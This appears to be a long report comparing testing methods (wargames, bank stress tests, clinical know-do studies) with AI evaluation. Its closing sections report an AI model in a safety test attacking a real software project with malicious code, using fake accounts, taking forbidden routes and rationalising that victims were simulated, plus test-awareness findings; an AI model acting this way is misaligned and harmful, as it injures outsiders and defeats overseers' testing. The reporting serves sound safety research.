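The best-known dispute about umpires' rulings arose from a military game that did not involve AI. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002 with more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations, and its final report calls it the country's largest joint experiment to date. Some units moved real ships, aircraft and troops, while others existed only in a computer simulation. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting that was supposed to defeat an enemy quickly through better information and coordination.

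The game was set in 2007. The Blue team played the US military, and the Red team, led by retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played the forces of a rogue commander in a country resembling Iraq or Iran. According to War on the Rocks, General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised beforehand that the opposing force "has the ability to win here".

Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July and moved its ships into the Gulf. Van Riper decided that war was coming and struck first. To keep Blue from intercepting his plans, he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

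The umpires ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, and the rest of the fleet returned to the game. The umpires based the number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise", according to Van Riper's 2002 report *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Defense Department partly declassified in 2024.

From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. Red units were told to switch on their air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and to turn off any that Blue failed to destroy. At one stage, the night-time rules for land forces let Blue, but not Red, start a fight. When Blue was too weak to capture four islands, the organizers had Red surrender two of them. They also refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, which he considered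 Red's most important way of offsetting Blue's superior technology. He gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

Blue also had equipment that Red could not match. Red had to justify each of its weapons in detail, but Van Riper calculates that Blue fired 67 more missiles of one type than the US would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

Kernan defended the restart at a press briefing that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. By his account, the organizers had to test many ideas with real troops in a limited time, and the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a war, Blue would have waited for poison gas to clear, but the aircraft could not wait. Kernan said, "So we basically said he can't do it right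 now."

Kernan also gave reasons to doubt that the sinking was realistic. Real ships had to stay in approved lanes near the shore, and the simulation automatically moved their virtual counterparts there too. The navy would normally have kept its ships over the horizon. The organizers had also switched off some of the virtual ships' defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic. He recalled the navy complaining that it never fights this way.

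According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer assessed the damage and then learned that a flaw in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by such a missile, Blue lost only one ship fewer, so the flaw doesn't explain most of the losses. But his recount didn't address the position of the ships, so the sinking was not good evidence of what would happen to a real fleet.

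Restarting was reasonable, since thousands of people would otherwise have had nothing to do. Some of the later results were also still useful. Kernan described a commander who stayed in contact with more than 400 planners while flying across the country, which tested the communications equipment whether or not Red was free to fight back.

But the restart did prevent a fair test of whether Blue's methods would defeat an enemy who could adapt. Kernan denied that the organizers had fixed the outcome in advance, and his account supports him in one respect, since only two of the four main concepts went forward as more or less ready. He said of another that "it ain't ready yet". The official report was more favorable, calling Millennium Challenge "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Jones found that it describes the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately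 unsuccessful".

People who run AI governance games can address this by recording every ruling that overrides a player, with the reason for it, and reporting separately what happened before and after each one. At Eastmere, the facilitator might decide that the vendor answers the phone on Saturday after all, because the managers still need to practise restoring 3,000 payments. The practice would be worthwhile, but Eastmere couldn't then claim the exercise had shown it could fix the problem in a weekend.

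### Can AI models stand in for the players?

Language models could play hundreds of sessions in the time it takes to arrange one with senior officials. That would solve the problem of having too few sessions, provided the models behave like the people they replace.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarizes a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the US and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. These findings may not hold for current models, since the models of 2024 are long out of date. The design is still the right one because it compared models with people on the same task.

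Payne's own study, published in February, is a tournament between three models that have since been superseded: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

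The models bluffed, reasoned about what their opponents believed, and escalated in response to threats more often than they gave way. They rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack, but none chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. These figures come from very few games. Claude played six of each kind, and six wins out of six are compatible with a true winning rate as low as 54%. Still, when models are the players, a sentence about a time limit may change the outcome more than the policy under study.

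Payne finds that the models' behaviour fits some of the ideas of well-known nuclear strategy theorists about commitment, escalation and misperception, and conflicts with others. This shows that the models can produce recognizable strategic reasoning, but not that they choose as human leaders would, because no people played the game. The theorists' work was also presumably in the models' training data, so some resemblance was likely. Having former officials play the same scenarios, with the same options and deadlines, would provide a much better comparison. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only after researchers have calibrated them against known patterns of human reasoning.

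In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) use models to explore what a policy might do in a scenario. They started with short stories, set about five years in the future, about harm from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had already suggested remedies, such as news publishers being open about their use of AI. There were 31 remedies for political manipulation, and a government could adopt or reject each one, which gives 2³¹, or just over two billion, combinations.

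A language model rewrote each story as if a particular set of remedies were in force. Another step used a model to rate the old and new versions for severity and for the number of people affected, both from 1 to 5. The researchers had aligned this model with ratings by members of the public. A search program then looked for sets of remedies with a high score on

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is the public's support for the remedies. The weights α, β and γ let a policymaker decide how much each should count. M gives severity a weight of 0.65 and the number of people affected a weight of 0.35. If a set of remedies lowered a story's severity from 4 to 3 and its reach from 4 to 3.5, M for that story would be 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

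With equal weights, the program selected only a few cheap and popular remedies, but when reducing harm had the most weight, it selected many varied ones. The cost estimates are a weak point because the researchers made them themselves and agreed only moderately with one another.

The human evidence behind M consists of people's ratings, so a good match could show at most that the model judges stories as the public does. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and they intend the method as a way to choose policies for closer study. The method is also limited because nobody in the simulation tries to get round the rules, as the freight company might by ranking applicants without rejecting any. A model asked to rewrite a story with the policy in place has no particular reason to invent that response, whereas a wargame gives someone the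 job of doing so.

Models could do that job too, if a person checks their ideas. Before their own session, Eastmere's managers could have a model play the vendor a hundred times and collect every excuse it gives for not switching the software off. A lawyer could read the list in an hour, cross out the implausible excuses and check whether the contract covers the rest. How often the model gave each excuse would be weak evidence of how real vendors behave.

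## What have bank stress tests shown about passing a test?

A bank stress test calculates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession or market crash, and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. Unlike most crisis games, it has a numerical result and a pass mark. Two giant American mortgage companies and a large European bank needed rescuing within months of passing.

### A worked example

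Suppose a bank has lent out $100 billion and has $12 billion of capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Its capital ratio is 12%. (Real rules count safer assets at less than their full value, but this example counts every loan in full.)

The supervisor then describes a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (regreport.info, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). A model turns the scenario into a loss rate for each type of loan. The rates below are made up.

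| Step | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | | 12.0 |
| Losses on home loans | 3% of 40 | −1.2 |
| Losses on commercial property loans | 10% of 20 | −2.0 |
| Losses on other loans | 7% of 40 | −2.8 |
| Income during the recession, before losses | | +2.5 |
| Capital left | | 8.5 |

The bank ends with a ratio of 8.5%. The minimum is 4.5%, so it passes comfortably.

Since 2020, the result has also helped to set how much capital a large US bank must hold in normal times. The bank needs the basic minimum of 4.5% plus a buffer, which is the projected fall in its capital ratio added to a year of planned dividends (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). Here the ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points. If dividends use up another 0.7 points, the buffer is 4.2% and the bank must hold 8.7%.

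The result depends on the estimated loss rates. If commercial property loans lost 35% instead of 10%, the bank would lose another $5 billion and its capital ratio would fall to 3.5%, below the minimum. A pass means the bank would survive this particular recession if the loss estimates are accurate.

### The test that worked

The US government ran a successful stress test during the financial crisis. By late 2008, investors knew that large American banks had lost a great deal on mortgages but couldn't tell which banks had lost how much, so they assumed the worst about all of them. In February 2009 the government announced a test of the 19 largest. The results, published in May, showed that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, and the government gave them six months to raise it. Nine of the ten raised the money from private sources. Bank shares recovered after the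 results came out, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

Many investors had expected the test to be a whitewash. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury during the test, gives several reasons why they came to believe the results. The scenario was worse than forecasters expected and included a further steep fall in house prices, which investors feared most. Supervisors themselves examined the banks' data and assumptions. The government also published the scenario, the basic method and a result for each bank, so analysts could compare the figures with their own. More than half of the banks fell short, which probably helped too, because a test designed only to calm people would have been unlikely to produce that result.

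The Treasury also offered capital to any bank that couldn't raise its share privately. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call this backing critical to the test's credibility. Without it, an announcement that ten large banks were short of capital might have started a panic. The government was guaranteeing some bank borrowing at the same time, and the Federal Reserve was supporting markets in other ways, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the test.

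### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and in mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion worth. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had spent almost a decade developing a stress test, which took effect in 2002. Admirers called the test "state of the art". Three economists, including the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met its standard.

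Both companies reported more than enough capital to pass the test in all 24 quarters that it was in force. On 6 September 2008, about two months after the last of those quarters ended, the government took them over. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame and colleagues reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business, and found that its model was badly out of date. OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the older data, a borrower who had put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, the same calculation on recent data gave a ratio of 16. At the end of 2007, OFHEO's model predicted that about 0.5% of mortgages would default within two years,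 but about 2% did.

Re-estimating the model every quarter, without adding variables, would have cut its errors during the housing bust by about half. These comparisons use the actual path of house prices, which no supervisor could have known in advance. But the old and updated models both used the same prices, so the improvement came from the newer data.

OFHEO's scenario was also too mild, with house prices falling 11% from their peak, compared with almost 18% in the real bust. Frame and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in itself, because few people foresaw such a fall, and a test severe enough to rule out every failure would make lending very expensive. They are more critical of the timing. The scenario had prices rise slightly for two and a half years before they fell, which gave new mortgages time to get through the years when borrowers are most likely to default. With the real path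 of prices and a better model, the test would have shown a shortage of capital for these mortgages by the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

Even then, a third problem would have remained, because the test covered only mortgages that the companies already had, as if they would stop doing business that day. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test at the end of 2005 couldn't have included them. In 2002, GAO had advised against including future business because any assumptions about it would be speculative. That was true, but leaving it out meant assuming there would be none, which was certain to be wrong.

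OFHEO's failure to update the model had legal and political causes. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter and had to follow a cumbersome public procedure to change any of them. The companies also spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and Congress controlled OFHEO's budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget was conditional on replacing its director. Under that pressure, OFHEO might have been slow to demand more capital even if its model had been secret.

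An AI certificate could become outdated in the same ways. Suppose a certifier tests the fraud model at Eastmere, the fictional benefits agency, on last year's claims. The vendor may update the model in March, and in April a factory closure may bring in hundreds of claimants whose incomes are very different from last year's. So the certificate needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner.

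### Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank

Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, passed the European Banking Authority's stress test in July 2011 with a projected capital ratio of 10.4% after two bad years. The pass mark was 5%. That October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

The test measured whether losses would use up a bank's capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was a shortage of cash. It had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and lenders became reluctant to renew it because they were worried about Dexia's holdings of Greek and other government debt. The bank in the worked example could fail in the same way. Suppose it has $10 billion in cash and $40 billion of loans from other institutions that it has to renew every week. If lenders refuse to renew half of these loans on Monday, it needs $20 billion that day and has only $10 billion. Its capital is still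 $12 billion, but most of its money is tied up in mortgages.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had never taken the Federal Reserve's main stress test. According to the Federal Reserve's review that April, the rules for growing banks put the bank's first test in 2024, three years after its assets passed $100 billion. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. When it announced a loss on selling some of them, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

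Testing the bank earlier might not have helped. In the Federal Reserve's recent scenarios, interest rates usually fell, as they tend to in a recession. Falling rates would have made the bank's bonds more valuable, so it might well have looked stronger in the test. A broader set of scenarios, like the eight for a benefits agency, would have been more likely to expose the weakness, but only if the supervisor had included the bank and counted the losses on its bonds.

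### Reassurance in good times

Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argued in 2012 that these failures were part of a pattern. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, they concluded that tests of the whole financial system give poor early warning but can be quite effective for managing a crisis that has already begun. They knew of no such test before 2008 that had identified the weaknesses behind the crash.

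Their explanation is that a financial system tends to look healthiest just before a crisis, when credit is cheap, asset prices are high and few borrowers default. A model fitted to data from those years will project small losses, and supervisors who see good results may relax when they should be worrying. In 2009, everyone already knew that something was wrong, so the test only had to show where the problems were and how large.

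The Federal Reserve tries to correct for this by making its scenario harsher in good times. Unemployment in the scenario always has to peak at 10% or more, so it rises further when it starts lower. But a harsher scenario doesn't help if the model underestimates what a recession would do to a new type of loan.

The same problem makes good results hard to interpret. According to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026), large banks' total capital fell by less in the 2026 test than in any year since the 2020 reform. The banks may have become safer, but the scenario or the models may also have been gentler, or the banks may have got better at preparing for the test. One way to separate these explanations would be to run the new test on the banks' old accounts and the old test on their new ones.

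Most banks that pass a stress test don't fail, but their survival is weak evidence that the test was right, because most of them never face a recession as bad as the one in the test.

### Should banks know what is in the test?

Publishing a test encourages those who take it to prepare for the test instead of the danger it is meant to measure. In the worked example, suppose the published model assumes that loans for holiday flats lose 3% in a recession, when they would really lose 10%, the same as commercial property. The bank could move its $20 billion from commercial property into holiday flats. Its projected losses would fall by $1.4 billion, but its real risk wouldn't change.

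Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned in a 2016 speech that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system" (quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, 2020). Some banks gamed the tests with only partial disclosure. In the late 2010s they bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Barr points out that they would have given little protection in a real recession, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as the economy worsened.

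Letting banks write the models doesn't solve the problem. Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs found that banks using their own models tended to "model their stress away", according to Central Banking's *Banks tend to game stress tests, Fed economists say*.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that banks may avoid useful lending for fear of failing a test they can't see. For example, suppose a bank could earn $20 million by lending to small businesses, but thinks there is a 25% chance that the secret model treats such loans harshly enough to make it fail, which would cost it $100 million. The expected cost of $25 million is more than the bank would earn, so it doesn't lend, even if the loans are sound and would create jobs.

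The supervisor could make the test easier. If that reduced the chance of failing to 15%, the expected cost would be $15 million and the bank would lend, but banks that deserved to fail would also find it easier to pass. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be the better policy, for example when a shortage of capital would do little damage. Their result shows that a secret test isn't automatically stricter or safer, but it concerns an idealized bank and doesn't settle how much the Federal Reserve should publish.

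A secret test is also hard to check. Kupiec complains in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders know little about the accuracy of supervisors' models because the details are confidential. The Fannie Mae case is evidence both for and against disclosure. OFHEO's published model was easy to exploit and difficult to change, but Frame and colleagues could work out exactly why it failed only because OFHEO had published its parameters.

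People who test AI oversight could avoid part of this dilemma by publishing old cases and keeping current ones secret. A certifier could tell every vendor which rules it checks and how it scores, and release each set of invented case files, with the answer key, after its last use. Vendors could then contest the marking, and researchers could look for errors, without either group learning which faults next year's cases contain. Bank supervisors can't do this as easily because they use much the same model every year.

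### The Federal Reserve opens its models

American banks have largely won their argument for more disclosure about the Federal Reserve's stress test. In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the test, and bank trade associations sued it that month for keeping parts of the process secret. In October 2025, it asked for public comment on its models, how it designs scenarios and the scenarios for 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025).

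Barr opposed this, comparing full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He expected banks to object to whatever raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about risks that the models underestimated. If so, each round of comments would make the test a little weaker. He preferred to set capital requirements by ordinary rules instead of the test, at a similar overall level, and keep the test as a flexible way to look for weaknesses.

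The first effect was a delay in updating banks' capital buffers. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept each bank's existing buffer until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. The banks took the 2026 test, but the results did not change how much capital they had to hold. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate and had frozen buffers "at outdated levels".

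*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The final rules closely follow the proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Every year, the public will be able to comment on the scenarios and any major change to the models. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level.

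Averaging two years' results makes planning easier but delays the response to new danger. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in one year's test and 5 in the next, the average is 4, so for a year its buffer will be one point smaller than the latest result implies.

Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, thinks the changes will considerably weaken the tests and therefore the banks. Bank associations say openness will make the tests more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, agrees with Barr that the tests would be more useful as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses than as a formula for setting capital requirements.

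It is too early to tell who is right. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes an official who says supervisors can catch gaming by watching how banks change their portfolios. Supervisors did eventually deal with the recession contracts, but only after banks had used them to lower their results. OFHEO's experience is a warning about letting a model go stale, but OFHEO never re-estimated its model, while the Federal Reserve is a much stronger agency and has planned for changes. The most revealing evidence over the next few years will be how often the Federal Reserve makes a model tougher after banks object.

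### Stress tests for AI in finance

Financial supervisors are starting to consider scenarios in which AI causes or worsens a financial crisis. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It said they must start running such tests so that firms would be ready for AI-driven market shocks.

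The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, agrees that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI, but rejects the committee's charge that the Bank is waiting to see what happens. The Bank is working out a range of possible economic outcomes from AI, which will feed into its existing tests, and is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational exercises. She doesn't promise a separate AI stress test. A joint group of authorities and firms has already published two scenarios for cyberattacks that use AI.

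The Bank is also working with other countries on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets. It wants to know when the agents would make a crash worse by all doing the same thing at once, such as selling the same bonds. Testing each bank separately would probably miss this, because a trading system could behave sensibly at every bank and still cause trouble if fifty banks use it.

Shared suppliers pose a similar problem. A bank's own test can include the loss of its AI provider, but it can't show whether that provider could meet demands from every bank at once. Since 2024, British authorities have been able to oversee companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, once the Treasury designates them. It had not designated any when Breeden wrote in April. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

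Breeden's letter says that financial firms don't yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threaten the whole system, but that this could change quickly. Adding AI risks to existing tests is therefore a defensible way to begin. But Parliament will find it harder to see whether the AI part was severe, or what it showed, than if AI had its own test and results.

### How far does the comparison go?

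Bank supervisors have two advantages over anyone who tests AI governance. First, they can measure nearly everything in money, so they can add mortgage losses to credit card losses and compare the total with capital. Nobody can sensibly add up 20 wrongly suspended benefit payments, one leaked medical file and a hiring tool that disadvantages women. Second, bank supervisors have decades of data on how borrowers behave in recessions. An agency that replaces its AI model every few months will never have 18 years of records on one model, as OFHEO had on mortgages.

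This makes a pass mark for AI oversight much harder to justify. Unlike a minimum capital ratio, a rule that auditors must find 80% of planted faults isn't based on how much harm the other 20% would do, and even a precise estimate of the auditors' hit rate wouldn't fix that. A bank that is $3 billion short also knows how much to raise, but an agency whose auditors found 65% of the faults doesn't know whether it needs more staff, better logs or a different model.

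The ways in which bank tests failed are more useful, because they don't depend on money:

| Weakness in a bank test | Banking example | What to check in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dexia ran short of cash, not capital | Whether accurate decisions would still arrive too late to help claimants |
| Severity | House prices rose before they fell | Whether the vendor, the staff and the phone lines could all fail in the same week |
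| Staleness | Fannie Mae's model used mortgages from before 1998 | Whether the model, the procedure and the mix of cases are the same as in the test |
| Gaming | Banks bought contracts that paid out in the scenario | Whether staff prepared only for the faults in last year's test |

A proper stress test is still possible for the parts of oversight that can be measured in a natural unit, such as hours of work. In the Eastmere managers' game, the update stopped 3,000 payments. Reviewing all the files at 26 minutes each would take 1,300 hours. The four officers have eight hours a day between them for reviews, so they would need about 163 working days. If they dropped all other work and each spent 7.5 hours a day on reviews, they would still need about 43 working days, and nobody would be free to answer the phones when thousands of people called about their money.

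The figure of 3,000 is a guess, and Eastmere has no history of faulty updates on which to base a better one. It can avoid guessing by starting from the failure and working backwards, a method banks call a *reverse stress test*. Suppose the agency decides that no claimant should wait more than ten working days for a wrongly stopped payment. In that time, the four officers can review about 690 files if they do nothing else. Eastmere's managers can then list everything that could wrongly stop more than 690 payments at once, such as a software update or a mistyped threshold. For each one, they can decide whether to prevent it or arrange a way to restart payments before every file has been read.

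## Do people and AI models behave in a test as they do in real use?

Doctors often know the right thing to do for a patient but don't do it. Health researchers call this the *know-do gap*. They measure it by giving the same doctors a hypothetical case and an unannounced visit from an actor pretending to have the same illness.

In 2014, Jishnu Das and colleagues trained 17 local people in Delhi to act as tuberculosis patients and sent them on 250 visits to 100 private practitioners, only 29 of whom had a standard medical degree. They published the results a year later in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. The practitioners had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors, and they detected only about 5% of them. Visits lasted six minutes on average, and the practitioners handled 21% of them correctly by India's national standards.

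Sixty-nine of them also worked through a hypothetical case of likely tuberculosis. Fifty (73%) ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test for the hypothetical patient, but only seven (10%) ordered one for the actor. So at least 43 knew to order a test but didn't order one for the actor. This was a small pilot with volunteers, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the gap is too large to be chance.

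Tests with hypothetical patients leave out pressures of real practice, such as patients who object to the cost of an X-ray or are waiting outside. Zachary Wagner, Manoj Mohanan and colleagues studied such pressures in *Science* in 2024, using actors who asked 2,282 Indian practitioners for help with a child's diarrhoea. The right treatment is a cheap mixture of salts and sugar. When the actor showed a preference for it, practitioners prescribed it 27 percentage points more often. Many failures to prescribe it had causes that more teaching about diarrhoea would not have fixed. The researchers estimated that practitioners' mistaken ideas about what patients wanted explained 42% of the failures, while lack of stock explained 6% and financial incentives 5%.

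Being watched also changes what doctors do. In Tanzania, Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu asked patients what had happened in their consultations before and after a research team arrived to observe. Care improved when the observers came in, then returned to its usual level within about 10 to 15 patients.

An announced exercise for auditors has both problems, because the case is hypothetical and someone is watching. It measures what auditors can do when they are paying attention, which may be much better than what they do in a busy week. The difference matters when an organization decides what to fix. In Delhi, at most seven (14%) of the 50 practitioners who knew the right answer acted on it. If that share stayed the same, teaching the right answer to everyone else would raise the proportion who order a test only from 10% to 14%. Similarly, Eastmere's officers already know they should read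 the whole file, and would probably do so in an exercise.

### Unannounced exercises and ordinary records

The simplest remedy is to keep the timing of the exercise secret. This stops people from preparing, but they still know about the exercise once it starts. In the United States, hospital inspectors arrive without warning and stay for several days. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017 that 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small and could partly be chance, but it suggests that care improved while the inspectors were there.

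Surprise inspections may also reveal less than people expect. When Lars Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections, the unannounced ones were no better at finding problems, perhaps because faults in equipment, staffing and procedures are hard to hide even with months of notice. Surprise should matter more for habits that people can change for a day, such as reading a file properly.

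An invented case that nobody recognizes as a test, like GAO's fake applications, prevents both preparation and extra attention. Ordinary records also avoid the problem, because staff created them before anyone thought of a test, and they cover thousands of cases at almost no cost. But they contain only what a person or system wrote down, and they don't include the correct decision for each case. Eastmere's log shows that an officer had a file open for 14 seconds, which is strong evidence that the officer didn't review it properly, but the log doesn't show whether a 27-minute review reached the right decision.

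The two methods work better together. Eastmere could plant invented claims to measure errors, then use the log to compare how long officers spend on invented claims and on real ones of similar length. If officers spend 25 minutes on the invented claims and ten on the real ones, they have probably learned to recognize the fakes, and their scores on the fakes are weak evidence of how well they normally work.

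### Can an AI model tell that it is in a test?

Researchers also test real AI models in invented organizations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. An agency could run a similar test before letting a model stop anyone's payments. The difficulty is *test awareness*, in which the model recognizes the situation as a test and may act differently because of it.

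*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two beliefs a model may form during a test. The model may conclude that its surroundings are fake, so nothing it does can hurt anyone. This could make it more reckless than it would be in real use, and the test would then overstate the danger. Or it may conclude that someone is checking its conduct, which could make it more careful and hide the danger.

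Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading the reasoning it writes while it works, and by asking it afterwards what the exercise was for. The two methods can give very different results. In a set of invented cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the task might be a test of its conduct. When the researchers later asked it what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The question may have prompted the guess, or the model may have recognized the test without writing this down. Neither method can show which happened, because both depend on what the model writes about itself.

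Models also make the opposite mistake and take real use for a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its model's real work inside the company. For a widely used model, even that small share could amount to many cases.

### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, this mistake affected people outside the laboratory. UK AISI was testing several models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

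In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, then created fake accounts to push for the code's approval. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". The project never accepted the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm. At first, AISI could not say to what extent the model had believed the situation was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

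The test also had unintended faults. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions in some versions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs in which it received such instructions. AISI accepts that its design choices contributed to the incident, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

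Anthropic did not treat the model's confusion as an excuse. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and rated it about as serious as an earlier incident in which the same model had published malicious software during another test. In a separate assessment of its own earlier incidents, Anthropic says it had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. AISI had given the model no such assurance.

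### The same gap in a machine

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst run without internet access to find out whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. They started just before the model submitted the code and gave the model a summary of its work so far, as happens routinely in long tasks. They added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Another program imitated the responses of the outside world. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

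With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

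This closely resembles the result in Delhi. The question put to the model corresponds to the hypothetical case, and the task corresponds to the actor. An examiner who only asked Mythos 5 what it would do would have been badly misled. The causes may be quite different, though, since a model has no patients waiting. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made finishing look acceptable, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

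When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave arguments that support the researchers' suspicion. It often cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although it really was 2026. It also argued that no responsible test would involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be fictional. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the situation was simulated. Honest confusion would presumably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

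Other models had the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap in only three models when they asked just whether the maintainer was real. The replay also started with an attack already under way, so it tests whether a model will stop attacking rather than whether it would have started.

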